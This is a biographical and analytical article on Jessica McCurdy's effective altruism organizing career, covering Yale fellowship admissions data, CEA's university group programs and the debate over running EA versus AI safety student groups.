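# Jessica McCurdy's career, from student organizing at Yale to leading university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism

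## Background and student organizing at Yale, 2017 to 2021

Jessica McCurdy is an effective altruism organizer who has worked mainly on supporting student groups. They became involved in the movement in 2017 as a student at Yale University and then joined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where, according to McCurdy's *Growing Requires Growth* (2026), they had spent their entire full-time career. At CEA they built and led programs for university groups, including an accelerator for people starting new ones. They became Head of Groups in 2023 and Director of Community Growth in 2025, and announced in 2026 that they were leaving.

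Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. *The costs of being consequentialist*, a psychology paper on how people judge such views, gives the example of an effective altruist who would donate to a charity that fights malaria in poor countries before donating to a local community center for the elderly. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the nonprofit that supports EA groups, runs EA conferences and hosts the EA Forum, the website where McCurdy has published most of their writing. A university group is a club that introduces EA ideas on a campus and connects members to careers and programs. The students who run it, whether paid or volunteer, are called organizers.

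Most of these groups teach newcomers about EA through an "introductory fellowship", a course with weekly readings and a weekly discussion. Columbia EA (2025), for instance, advertised its version as an eight-week, discussion-based program on using careers and other resources to do good. Organizers care about the fellowship because curious students either become members or lose interest during it, and much of McCurdy's work at Yale went into running it.

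McCurdy studied cognitive science. They also led the campus group, Yale EA, helped start groups elsewhere and created trainings and workshops for other organizers, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff biography, *Jessica McCurdy*. In later forum comments, posted as jessica_mccurdy, they recalled being drawn to the group partly because it was "so skeptical about everything", while other communities on campus often refused to engage with certain arguments. McCurdy found the early retreats intense and often felt out of place, but did not regret going. They held several part-time jobs in college, and being paid to run the group let them spend that time on organizing instead. In their last semester they no longer needed the money and turned it down.

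### The summer 2020 online fellowship

In the summer of 2020, McCurdy ran the Yale fellowship online with Anna Mouland, Kaleem Ahmid and Thomas Woodside. The plan was for organizers of new EA groups at McGill and Northeastern to learn the format by helping to run it, recruit board members from among the fellows, and then hold their own fellowships in the fall. McCurdy's *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* describes how the fellowship went in enough detail for another group to copy it.

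Eighty people applied for 16 places. The organizers turned away applicants whose own universities had fellowships, except for an incoming Yale first-year who was keen to join the Yale board in the fall. They hid the names on the remaining applications and scored each one from 1 to 5 on altruism, effectiveness (the drive to do as much good as possible rather than just some), receptiveness, open-mindedness and enthusiasm. For receptiveness, they considered how compatible the careers an applicant had in mind were with the paths EA favors. For open-mindedness, they asked applicants about a recent time they had changed their minds and had them argue both sides of something they believed. They also scored experience from 1 to 3, favoring newcomers. McCurdy took the idea of scoring separate traits from the interviewing advice in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

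Two organizers read each application, and the group ranked applicants by mean score in a meeting that lasted nearly four hours. They invited 44 people to interviews of at least half an hour. Applicants read a short introduction to EA beforehand and came ready to give their reactions. The interviewers scored the same traits again and added a score for fit with the discussion format. Each organizer then picked a top four or five from the people they had interviewed, using the scores as a guide rather than a rule. McCurdy admits that the organizers should have taken more care to average scores across interviewers.

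One of the 16 dropped out before the start. The other 15 met weekly on one 75-minute video call, which split at random into four rooms, each with an organizer. Fellows typed questions into the chat and voted on which to discuss. Because the groups were random, nobody spent the whole summer with a quiet group or a weak moderator, and the fellows all got to know each other. Outside the calls, 14 of the 15 signed up for at least one individual conversation with an organizer.

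Average attendance was 95%, and all 15 fellows finished. When asked how likely they were to recommend the fellowship to a friend, 87% answered 9 or 10 out of 10. Five of the six Northeastern fellows joined their group's board, as did four of the five from McGill and the one from Yale, and a fellow from Northwestern began setting up a fellowship there. McCurdy expected much of the program's value to come from strengthening the McGill and Northeastern groups and from the number of fellows who joined boards, which made the two new groups more likely to last.

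These results were better than McCurdy usually got at Yale, and in the retrospective McCurdy guesses at the reasons. The first is the pandemic, when "people desired social interaction", internships had fallen through, and students had free time. McCurdy also credits the selective admissions, the mixed discussion rooms, the early effort to build a social circle, the individual conversations, and the care the organizers took with sensitive subjects. On the board members in particular, McCurdy notes that fewer of these fellows than usual were about to graduate, and that the organizers had promoted group organizing all summer, starting in the interviews.

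The program's design could not separate these causes, because they were all present in a single cohort of 15. The board figures are even weaker evidence, since the organizers had admitted the Yale student partly because that student wanted to join the board, and two young groups presumably had seats to fill. Surveys before and after the fellowship did not help much either. Woodside analyzed them and found a statistically significant change on only one question, whether more people should work on biosecurity. McCurdy pointed out that the organizers had asked far too many questions for a sample of 15. With that many questions, chance alone would produce about one positive result.

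### Testing the admissions scores

One of the guesses could be partly checked, because Yale EA had kept its interview scores for several cohorts. It had also been one of the few groups that recommended selective fellowships to others. It had sensible reasons for this. Keen applicants set good norms, fellows who know places are scarce turn up, and a small cohort needs only a few trusted moderators. Then the organizers noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in had become some of the group's most engaged members.

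McCurdy and Woodside therefore compared interview scores with later engagement in four cohorts, from spring 2019 to summer 2020. They ranked the fellows once by total interview score and once by how involved they became, with equally involved fellows sharing a rank. Becoming president of Yale EA ranked highest, followed by joining the executive team, and then by joining the board, attending regularly or mentoring after graduation. Facilitating a later fellowship ranked lower, followed by attending a few events or attending only the fellowship itself. Fellows who dropped out "never to be seen again" ranked last.

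To compare the two rankings they used Spearman's rho, which measures how far two orderings of the same people agree. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if knowing a person's place in the first gives no help in guessing their place in the second. Without ties the formula is

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of people and d is the gap between a person's two ranks. For 15 fellows, a rho of zero corresponds to a typical gap of about six places. The measure suited the data because the organizers trusted their orderings more than the raw points behind them.

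The four results were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. None was statistically distinguishable from zero, and two had the wrong sign. Replying on the forum as ThomasW, Woodside later gave the confidence intervals and the number of people interviewed for each cohort.

| Cohort | Interviewed | Admitted | Rho | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2018 | 37 | about 15 | not tested | – |
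| Spring 2019 | 22 | about 15 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | about 15 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | about 15 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | 16 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

McCurdy and Woodside reasoned that if the scores did not distinguish among the admitted fellows, there was no reason to think the last person admitted was more promising than the first person rejected, and the group might have been turning away future leaders. They tentatively withdrew Yale's advice. They now suggested that groups with room admit everyone above a baseline, and that groups without it promise the overflow a later place or send them to EA Virtual Programs, an online version of the course. The organizers also added a note to the forum version of the summer retrospective saying they no longer recommended its selection process.

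At Yale, applicants met the baseline if they completed the application, came to the interview, committed the time and said nothing plainly at odds with EA. With six facilitators, some of whom had only just finished the fellowship, the group could take up to 30 people. It kept the interviews, partly to signal that the course was serious. It also began to trial a checklist in place of the 1-to-5 scores, for later analysis only. McCurdy and Woodside said they would probably return to selective admissions if the checklist predicted engagement.

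Several readers thought the analysis could not support this conclusion. David Moss asked about range restriction. If a group admits only its top scorers, their scores will be similar, and such small differences cannot explain much. David Bernard made a related argument using basketball. Height has little to do with pay among professional players because short players have already been screened out, but teams are still right to prefer tall recruits. Similarly, a score might be useless for ranking fellows but still good for distinguishing them from rejected applicants. Bernard suggested measuring engagement for everyone who had applied.

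This matters more when the group turned away more people. Woodside conceded the point for fall 2018 and summer 2020, when the group admitted well under half of those it interviewed, but argued that the spring cohorts were much less affected because most interviewees got in. However, fall 2018 was not among the cohorts tested, and fall 2019, when the group admitted half, falls in between.

Suppose that scores and engagement follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 among everyone interviewed. If a group accepts only the top 15 of 40, the correlation among those accepted falls to about 0.3. If it accepts the top 15 of 22, as in the spring cohorts, the correlation falls to about 0.37. The spring cohorts are therefore better evidence, though selection still lowers their correlation. The summer cohort is also weaker evidence because each organizer chose from their own interviewees and the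 scores were never properly averaged.

The samples were also small. One commenter saw in the intervals a substantial chance that the scores worked well and the results were a fluke. That is right for any single cohort, since every interval in the table stretches to 0.5 or beyond. Pooling the four cohorts, with some sixty fellows in all, gives a more precise estimate. The mean correlation is about −0.05, with a margin of error a little under 0.3 in either direction. A correlation of 0.5 among interviewees would probably have been visible in the pooled figures, but one of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily have been missed.

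Woodside accepted that the scoring might be good, but argued that the burden of proof should lie with the people who want to use interviews, because they take a lot of time (at least 20 hours for the summer cohort alone) and leave room for unconscious bias. After two years the group had found no evidence in their favor. Woodside compared the position to carrying an umbrella through a string of gloomy San Francisco days on which it never rains. This is a fair way to make a decision with poor data, and it is more modest than the original post's claim that the scoring had "failed to predict what it was intended to predict". Woodside also accepted that scores might help a group that interviewed anyone who left an email address, since Yale's applicants had already filled out a long form, done some reading and shown up.

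Woodside knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved in the group, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. If the fellowship itself makes people engaged, Bernard's remedy of comparing fellows with rejected applicants would mix the effect of the course with how well the scores predict engagement. Another commenter suggested admitting people at random from across the range of scores, which would separate the two. Yale unintentionally did part of this in fall 2020, when it admitted everyone it interviewed, and Woodside said a cleaner analysis could follow once those fellows had had time to become involved or leave.

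McCurdy and Woodside acknowledged that the engagement ranking had problems too. It favored people who like running things, and it missed anyone who took the ideas seriously but had no time for the club or did not enjoy its company. It also relied on the memory of one organizer who had been there since 2018. If that organizer remembered the interview scores, this would more likely have raised the correlation between the two rankings than lowered it, so this reliance does little to explain why they were not correlated.

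The EA group at the London School of Economics soon ran a similar test on its own first fellowship, for which it had rejected about 60% of applicants. It had interviewed applicants by video in groups of four to six, with a facilitator taking notes on the discussion. As at Yale, the total application score did not correlate with engagement. It did predict a combined measure of performance, but mostly because of the interview score, and the scores for altruism, open-mindedness, commitment and career prospects added nothing useful. The organizers suggested putting nearly all the weight on the interview and using the written form only to screen out odd cases.

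The London result is therefore a partial exception to Yale's, since an interview that resembles the course can apparently predict who will do well in it. But the London group measured engagement only during the fellowship, and Yale wanted to know who would still be involved a year or two later. There is also reason for caution about the more striking London figures. Splitting the total score into its components raised the share of variation in performance that it explained from about 35% to almost 70%, but adding variables to a small dataset always raises that share. Higher written scores were also associated with lower engagement, which nobody could explain and which the group thought might be noise.

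### The pledge paper

McCurdy's undergraduate thesis dealt with people who already had the strong commitment that the fellowship was trying to build in students. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charity. *Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023), published in the *Journal of Personality*, compared people who had taken this pledge with a group matched by country. PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* lists 294 pledgers and 240 others, from six rich countries, which leaves two of the study's 536 participants unaccounted for.

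The pledgers had a wider circle of moral concern than the comparison group. They also scored higher on enjoyment of hard thinking and on actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence, and they were better at recognizing fearful faces. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were less inclined to seek the best possible option, which is a little surprising since they try to give to the most effective charities. The results on empathy and compassion were inconclusive.

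This study was far larger than anything Yale EA had run on itself, and it was published in a journal. Because it surveyed people at only one point in time, it cannot show whether open-minded people take the pledge or whether years among effective altruists make people describe themselves as open-minded. As PsyPost notes, it also did not measure income, which plausibly affects who can promise a tenth of it. The interview scores still have the problem of range restriction. Open-mindedness may well distinguish pledgers from the general public and still be of no use for choosing among 22 Yale students who have all volunteered to spend a semester debating ethics. McCurdy did not pursue this line of research and, when sharing the paper, described it as a project from a few years earlier that was no longer very relevant to them.

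### The claim about Yale alumni

Almost a decade after joining the Yale group, McCurdy described what its former members had gone on to do in *Jessica McCurdy's Shortform*. A former co-organizer had sent McCurdy a list of 15 people from the group who now do "exciting and important" work on global catastrophic risks, which are threats such as pandemics or advanced AI that could do severe harm worldwide. McCurdy wrote that some were perhaps among the ten people with the most effect on American AI policy as it relates to these risks. Others advise on hundreds of millions of dollars, hold political office or have founded organizations. They had all graduated within the previous five years. Outside that field, one former member runs a large global health organization and another is a researcher at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

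McCurdy did not name the 15, explaining that the post was a quick one and that they had not asked each person for permission. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the jobs or judge whether the work is important. McCurdy also said that the group's results "are not the median" and offered them as existence proofs that a student group can be followed by large results within a few years. The list does show this if the descriptions are accurate, but it cannot support McCurdy's stronger claim, at the top of the post, that running a group is among the most impactful things a student can do, because that depends on what these people would have done without the group.

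Ambitious students at top universities may end up in influential jobs whether or not they attend a group's meetings. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the post, asking whether CEA had ever followed up with people who came to one or two meetings and never returned. McCurdy made a similar point elsewhere in defending CEA's focus on top universities, arguing that they have the highest concentrations of people who will later have great influence, partly because of whom they admit.

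Yale EA's old admissions files contain a better comparison group than the one-time visitors. In the four cohorts from fall 2018 to spring 2020, Yale EA interviewed 111 applicants and admitted about 60. The other 50 or so wanted to join and passed the first screen but did not get in that semester, though a few came back later. If the interview scores were uninformative, as McCurdy and Woodside concluded, then admission was close to random, and a difference between the two groups' later careers would be good evidence of the fellowship's effect.

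## Building and leading CEA's university programs, 2021 to 2023

### From contractor to team lead

McCurdy started at CEA in mid-2021 as a contractor organizing retreats. CEA wanted more paid organizers at its "focus universities", about 17 schools it had picked mainly for the likely influence of their average graduate, and it hoped retreats would encourage students to apply for funding. In its update on that year's second quarter, CEA (2021) reported that McCurdy had 40 group leaders registered for an August retreat in the United States and was planning another in the United Kingdom. Attendees later rated their "likelihood to recommend" the American retreat at 8.5 out of 10 and the British one at 9.0, a measure CEA used for most of its organizer programs.

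CEA was also hiring someone to build support for many university groups at once, and more than 50 people applied. McCurdy took the job, part time at first. CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* (2021) describes the goal as a process to help two or three volunteers at any university start a group and give it a strong first semester. Seven groups joined a pilot that fall, and the program became the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP). *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) reports that by April 2022 McCurdy was working full time and Jesse Rothman had joined part time to lead broader support for university groups.

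Joan Gass, CEA's managing director and head of groups, left that June. Max Dalton announced the departure in *CEA's Managing Director is leaving CEA to join a new DC field-building organization* (2022) and named Rob Gledhill, Rothman and McCurdy as the people who would carry on Gass's work. Gledhill had been running support for city and national groups, and Rothman and McCurdy had been running UGAP.

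McCurdy was leading the university groups team by late summer 2023, but the date they took over is uncertain. In November 2022 Rothman posted the team's strategy, and McCurdy, Rothman and colleagues (2022) were still signing calls for applications together. Rothman did not co-write the team's next program review, in February 2023. McCurdy therefore probably took over between November 2022 and the following summer, though bylines are only indirect evidence of who was in charge.

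### How UGAP worked

UGAP took a couple of interested students and tried to help them build a mid-sized group. Applicants needed at least 25 hours of engagement with EA ideas, about the time an eight-week fellowship takes at three hours a week. McCurdy said that staff often thought the minimum should be higher, but that some very good organizers had come straight from a fellowship. CEA preferred groups with two or more organizers but accepted some with one.

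Staff interviewed applicants and raised several counterarguments. McCurdy said the most common reason for turning a group down was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. Staff told these applicants to read more and apply again.

Accepted organizers went through training and received a plan for their first semester. They would set up a table at the campus club fair, give an introductory talk, and recruit students for an introductory fellowship, which was the main part of the plan. CEA gave them an outreach guide, templates and a sample schedule so they did not have to design these themselves.

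Each group also had a mentor who had already organized a university group. After one online training session, mentors met their groups weekly during fellowship recruitment and every two weeks for the rest of the semester. CEA set the default length at 15 weeks and checked in with mentors about once a month.

CEA paid for group expenses and offered the main organizers a stipend. It held back part of the stipend until the end of the semester so staff could check that organizers had done what they agreed to do. By 2023 organizers had to ask for the stipend instead of getting it by default. McCurdy said CEA planned to spend about $1.5 million on university groups in 2022 across some 75 campuses, or an average of $20,000 each.

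### Rapid growth and the starter program

In the fall 2021 pilot, 105 students completed a fellowship at the seven universities, an average of 15 per group. Rothman and Gledhill reported a likelihood-to-recommend score of 9.1. They also listed a few new organizers who had become more involved in EA, including one who took the Giving What We Can pledge and three who attended a winter program run by another organization. However, at least two of the groups had a head start. Yale had already helped start the Georgetown group, where seven of 14 fellows wanted to help organize, and a CEA contractor had used the online courses to help start the Georgia Tech group.

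Thirty groups with more than 60 organizers took part in spring 2022, supported by 12 mentors. That April, CEA ended its separate programs for focus universities but kept UGAP. Gass explained in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* (2022) that the team had tried to serve too many kinds of groups at once. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had also rated CEA's services 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for other providers' services.

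Gass contrasted this with UGAP's "stellar" rating of 9.1 out of 10 from 32 groups. The comparison is weak because nobody had asked UGAP's participants to rate it against an alternative. The 9.1 also matches the score from the seven pilot groups and probably came from them alone, since most of the spring groups were still mid-semester.

Demand kept rising. About 50 more groups had filled out an interest form, and McCurdy's team doubted it could find enough mentors for them, so it added a two-week online "starter program" before the fall 2022 round. Organizers received a guide, attended a kickoff session on strategy and had one meeting with a mentor. The team hoped to help more groups and to learn enough about each to decide which were ready for UGAP and which mentors would suit them.

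Eighty-one groups from over 20 countries took part, and 56 went on to UGAP. Participants rated the starter program 8.63, which McCurdy's team called "decent but not great". In CEA's review, which McCurdy posted that October, the team said it had been a mistake to screen and mentor groups at the same time. Some organizers felt they were being interviewed when they had come for advice. The team was also training two new members, and it missed deadlines and sent out printed materials late. It thought it had encouraged a few groups whose organizers still needed to learn more about EA. The team had started the program because it expected a shortage of mentors, but the shortage never came.

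McCurdy did not think the team had grown too quickly, arguing that it is "a lot easier to notice mistakes than missed impact". A smaller program would have been tidier but might have left some groups without help. Her argument is reasonable but would justify almost any expansion, and the survey mostly covered organizers' experience of the program. Staff were enthusiastic about 20 of the organizers' answers on how their strategies had changed, unsure about seven and slightly concerned about one. The changes staff liked were usually toward CEA's own advice, so their ratings show that organizers took the advice but not whether it was good.

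### The fall 2022 results

The fall round was UGAP's largest. In their *Retrospective* (2023), Joris Pijpers, McCurdy and Jake McKinnon reported that 63 groups in 21 countries had completed it. These groups had 112 organizers, 104 of whom received a stipend. The 58 organizers who answered rated their likelihood to recommend the program at 9.04 on average, down slightly from 9.2 in the previous cohort. Mentors received an average rating of 8.7 from 56 organizers, who valued them for feedback on strategy, practical advice, accountability and emotional support.

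These figures are good evidence that the respondents liked the program, but only about half the organizers responded. If the other 54 would have rated it 7 on average, the score for the whole cohort would have been about 8.1. The wording of the question may also have raised the score, because CEA asked how likely organizers were to recommend that a new group apply, and an experienced organizer who had gained little could honestly answer 10. Nearly all the participants were also getting money from the program they were rating.

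To estimate results, CEA asked organizers how many "highly engaged EAs", its term for people seriously involved in the movement, their groups had. The review was skeptical of the term because organizers interpreted its definition very differently. Organizers from 27 groups counted 104 to 119 such people in total, of whom 55 to 66 had become highly engaged that semester, or about two per group. The review suggested that organizers tended to overestimate, and its "very, very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 people had become highly engaged who otherwise would not have.

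According to a footnote, that guess compares the groups with a world in which they did not exist, not with one in which they existed without UGAP. CEA had also asked organizers what would have happened without UGAP, and 20 replied. Ten thought their semester would have been the same or very similar. Eleven said they would still have run a fellowship, six would not have run one, and three would not have been organizers at all. Almost everyone said they would have felt less supported or less confident.

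If these answers were typical, about 30% of groups would not have had a fellowship without UGAP. Applying that share to the 15 to 25 people gives roughly five to eight who became highly engaged because of UGAP. This estimate is crude because it leaves out any improvement UGAP made to fellowships that would have happened anyway, and it relies on organizers guessing correctly what would have happened without the program. But it is closer to the difference UGAP made than either the satisfaction scores or the original guess.

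The round took almost 11 months of full-time staff work, including the retreat CEA ran for 38 of the participants. The authors concluded that the benefits were worth the staff and mentor time, but did not say how much the 104 stipends had cost. They were still trying to find out how much the stipends mattered, and whether the organizers who valued them were the ones CEA most wanted to support.

According to the review, almost 700 people across all the groups completed an introductory fellowship in 2022, and nearly 4,000 attended events that year. Of 54 organizers, 51 said they would host another fellowship. This suggests that many of the groups would survive their first semester, although stated plans are weaker evidence than a count a year later.

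Individual stories suggest that UGAP sometimes mattered a great deal. In a comment on *My Lament to EA*, a former participant described starting a group in Chile with UGAP's support, continuing with a CEA mentor and later joining CEA's groups team. They said counterfactual impact was hard to trace but suspected that this would not have happened without UGAP. Another organizer, at ENS in France, had trouble communicating with the program and was 80% confident that a mentor would not have been right for them. McCurdy replied that 80% was surprisingly high, since a mentor could have talked about EA ideas or the organizer's own career instead of the group.

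Twenty-five groups took part in the starter program without going on to UGAP, which gave CEA the start of a comparison group. Staff could have checked how many of those groups ran a fellowship that year. The comparison would have favored UGAP, because the groups that went on were presumably better prepared, but it could have shown whether new groups usually failed without a mentor.

### Splitting the program in two

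About a fifth of the fall 2022 organizers had more experience than UGAP was designed for, and several said that parts of it did not help them. In the starter program, too, experienced organizers had found the kickoff repetitive. McCurdy's team had a fairly clear idea of how to start a group, so it could give the same advice to dozens of universities, but it was much less sure what an established group should do.

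The team therefore limited UGAP to new and restarting groups. Organizers at established groups had rated mentoring as the most useful part of UGAP, so the team built a separate program around it, the Organizer Support Program (OSP). Rothman announced a pilot of OSP in *CEA uni groups team plans and priorities for next quarter* (2022). Any university organizer could apply, but OSP paid no stipends. The team hoped eventually to offer support ranging from a single call to a visit of several days by an experienced organizer.

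The pilot ran alongside the spring 2023 round of UGAP. CEA's later summer review dates the pilot to spring 2022, which is probably a mistake, since Rothman was still inviting applications for it in November 2022. The table shows the northern-hemisphere rounds of both programs.

| Round | Groups | Organizers | Likelihood to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGAP, fall 2021 | 7 | – | 9.1 |
| UGAP, spring 2022 | 30 | over 60 | – |
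| UGAP, fall 2022 | 63 | 112 | 9.04 (58 answers) |
| UGAP, spring 2023 | 26 | 33 | 8.94 (19 answers) |
| OSP, spring 2023 | 57 | 70 | 7.29 (34 answers) |
| UGAP, fall 2023 | 29 | 43 | round in progress |
| OSP, fall 2023 | 52 | 68 | round in progress |

UGAP shrank mostly because the team had narrowed it. The two programs together reached 83 groups in spring 2023, more than UGAP had the previous fall. McCurdy thought the number of new groups had leveled off at about 20 to 40 each semester and did not expect UGAP to keep growing. Funding for EA work had also fallen, and the team had raised its standard for admission. It planned to check whether its application scores predicted how organizers turned out, much as McCurdy and Woodside had done with the Yale interviews.

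OSP's score of 7.29 was well below UGAP's. After the spring, the team paid more attention to time zones when matching mentors with organizers, and asked both after three meetings whether they wanted to switch. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?*, CEA (2023) reported that likelihood to recommend rose in the fall, from 7.97 to 8.84 for OSP and from 9.00 to 9.34 for UGAP.

Some of this rise may come from survey timing. CEA surveyed the fall participants in their third week but the spring participants in the middle of the semester, and the spring scores had fallen further by the end of the semester, from 7.97 to 7.29 for OSP. Satisfaction with mentors also rose, but CEA had changed that question between the two surveys, as the review acknowledges.

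### Other work in summer 2023

In May 2023 the team held a summit for organizers from established groups before a London EA conference. Attendees rated it 7.68, and the more senior guests rated it 8.43. On average, attendees made about seven new connections. The team believed the summit had led groups to cooperate in useful ways they otherwise would not have, including on "residencies", in which experienced organizers visit a campus at the start of a semester. The team had not made clear who the summit was for, which disappointed some applicants, and it later thought it should have given the sessions more structure.

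More than 100 people applied for the team's summer internship, and four worked with the team. One rebuilt the system for handling UGAP and OSP applications, and two coordinated residencies. The team also gave small grants for groups' running costs. It admitted that running so many programs had left little time for new opportunities or for talking with organizers, but still thought it had made roughly the right choice.

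By then the team was collecting data on what participants did after the programs, such as taking a job at an EA organization or signing the giving pledge. The team said early figures suggested that the pledges and career advising calls alone justified the programs' costs, but warned that "many tricky counterfactuals" remained. These measures are better than satisfaction, but like satisfaction, they don't show how much difference the programs made, because students who volunteer to start an EA group are already more likely than most to take a pledge or seek advice about an altruistic career.

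### Why McCurdy preferred CEA to a campus

In October 2023, McCurdy explained in *Why you should (maybe) apply to the CEA University Groups Team!* why they had chosen CEA over running a group on a campus. They valued CEA's existing systems for budgets, hiring and performance reviews, and its experienced managers, who gave them more responsibility over time. They also liked their colleagues and building systems that could serve many groups. Not being tied to one university gave them a more normal work-life balance.

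A more personal reason was that McCurdy preferred working with organizers who were already excited about EA. McCurdy found it "a lot harder to introduce people to EA", which had been much of the work at Yale. At CEA, organizers did that, and McCurdy acknowledged that the team would have almost no impact without them.

McCurdy also gave reasons to work on a campus rather than at CEA. An organizer can watch a student go from knowing nothing about EA to having a high-impact career, while CEA's effects pass through several people and are harder to see. Organizers can also form closer relationships and spend more time with people in person. CEA has more bureaucracy, and its commitments to so many people make it harder to change direction quickly.

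Another of McCurdy's reasons was replaceability. If CEA does not hire a particular applicant, it will probably hire someone nearly as good, but a university without an organizer may have no group at all. This seems to have been a real consideration, since McCurdy had been one of more than 50 applicants for their own first permanent role at CEA.

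## Public arguments about student groups and AI safety

### An EA group or an AI safety group

In 2023, some university organizers were considering whether to run AI safety groups instead of EA groups. AI safety groups focus on reducing risks from advanced AI, and their members need not care about EA. Public interest in AI was growing fast, and organizers who already thought AI was the most important problem could reasonably ask why they were running a club about doing good in general.

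Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford's EA group and then helped set up an AI safety group at MIT, argued for putting more effort into AI safety groups in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building. At MIT, similar amounts of outreach had brought in about five times as many applications for AI safety programs as for EA programs. The AI safety programs also attracted about two dozen students with research experience or top results in international competitions, while the EA programs attracted very few. Jeyapragasan added that many people working on AI risk were not mainly motivated by impartial altruism, so a group did not need to teach it first. He acknowledged that the groups were too new to show whether students' initial interest would last.

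McCurdy's companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be*, appeared on June 26, 2023. It began as notes for an organizer summit, and McCurdy described it as "messy thoughts" that fell short of their usual standard. They wrote that if they were still running a group, they would be "pretty confused" about whether to switch. Because Jeyapragasan had favored AI safety groups, McCurdy focused on reasons not to run one. They also wrote only for readers who thought AI safety might well be the most important problem. The essay is good evidence of what McCurdy was weighing in mid-2023, but it is not balanced and contains almost no data.

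McCurdy's main advice was that organizers should do what they would be excellent at. Someone who runs a good EA group might run a mediocre AI safety group, because running a good one takes real knowledge of the field, or at least excitement about learning it, and enough credibility to talk to professors. EA groups also produce people who go into AI safety, and McCurdy thought an excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group, but called this "a bit handwavey" in a footnote. McCurdy added that personal fit can change, and that much of the work of running an AI safety group is ordinary administration.

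McCurdy thought EA groups had the better track record. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old, and they had unusually talented organizers, plenty of money and places at top universities, so their success might not last or spread. McCurdy also noted that almost everyone at the summit had been influenced by an EA group, but this is weak evidence because the summit was for people who ran university groups. A better argument was that AI safety groups might crowd out EA groups, as EA groups had once crowded out nearly all the separate student groups for Giving What We Can and the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Organizers who wanted both kinds would have to work to prevent this.

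An EA group also keeps more options open, because a new problem might turn out to matter more than AI and the field's needs were changing quickly. Some talented students might find EA's general question more appealing than a specific technical one. McCurdy conceded that many successful movements had been built around a single problem.

The last consideration was risk. Students who join an AI safety group might end up doing "capabilities" research, which makes AI systems more powerful. They could also annoy professors and damage the field's credibility. McCurdy thought AI safety groups emphasized careful reasoning less than EA groups did. An earlier argument for such groups, *AI safety university groups*, had also warned about bad first impressions and speeding up AI development. McCurdy guessed that the effect on capabilities was small, because AI companies already had no trouble hiring.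 A comment on Jeyapragasan's post, apparently by Jeyapragasan, gave a low-confidence estimate that the groups contributed about one part capabilities research to 20 parts safety research. Other commenters expected a worse ratio. One knew people who had gone through AI safety programs and then taken capabilities jobs when they could not or would not find safety jobs.

McCurdy marked one further objection as the weakest. It was that working backward from the people AI safety needed led to talent searches for theorists, doctoral programs for senior researchers and workplaces for project managers, but not to social clubs for undergraduates. A club where people make friends suits EA well because EA is a way of thinking about how to live. The choice between an EA group and an AI safety group might therefore depend on how well an organizer could run a research program, which is closer to what the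 Harvard and MIT groups were doing.

Several of these points treat EA groups as a source of AI safety workers, and McCurdy saw the tension. They wrote that it was generally bad to build an EA group to convince people to enter certain careers, and that organizers should introduce ideas and connect members to opportunities. The essay does not fully resolve this tension, because an organizer who chooses an EA group because it will yield more AI safety researchers already has a career in mind for the members, even without pushing anyone toward it.

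McCurdy and Jeyapragasan disagreed only slightly, and their views soon moved closer. *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)* (2024) is a write-up of a panel at a Boston conference later in 2023, where the moderator called their posts "dueling" and McCurdy objected to the word. Jeyapragasan now saw more value in EA groups, having noticed that many of the students most involved in AI safety already belonged to EA or joined it afterward. McCurdy said that people could plausibly get into AI safety without going through EA first, and that it made sense for both kinds of group to exist.

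### From mentoring to Kairos

By then CEA was supporting both. In 2023 it invited people running AI safety groups to its organizer retreats and paired them with experienced mentors through OSP, its mentoring program for organizers. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn this work into a separate organization.

Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, explained why AI safety groups needed their own support. No organization was coordinating student AI safety groups, and CEA had stepped in mainly because nobody else had. OSP still had a public identity tied to EA, which could put off organizers from outside the movement. AI safety groups also had different needs, including technical training and a different way of presenting themselves. Covarrubias planned to first copy what CEA offered EA groups, including a library of guides, and then develop new programs with established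 groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

In April 2024 CEA advertised for a co-founder, who would join only if the project received funding. Covarrubias and Topaz announced the new organization that October in *Introducing Kairos* (2024). Kairos took over the mentoring program, by then called the Fieldbuilder Support Program, and SPAR, which pairs people early in their careers with AI safety researchers for three-month projects.

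McCurdy was involved in the spin-off and presumably supported it, but the idea may have been someone else's. Covarrubias's role was in CEA's Groups team, and McCurdy was Head of Groups by the time of the Boston panel. The call for a co-founder is among the posts listed under jessica_mccurdy, so McCurdy publicly put their name to the plan. But Covarrubias's document mentions only that CEA had decided to create the role, not who proposed or approved it.

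Kairos soon took on funding as well as mentoring. In July 2025, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA and AI safety work, was handing its support for AI safety groups over to Kairos. The new fellowship gave each group an initial $500, then more money based on a budget that organizers drew up with their mentors. EA groups had to apply to CEA instead, which completed the separation.

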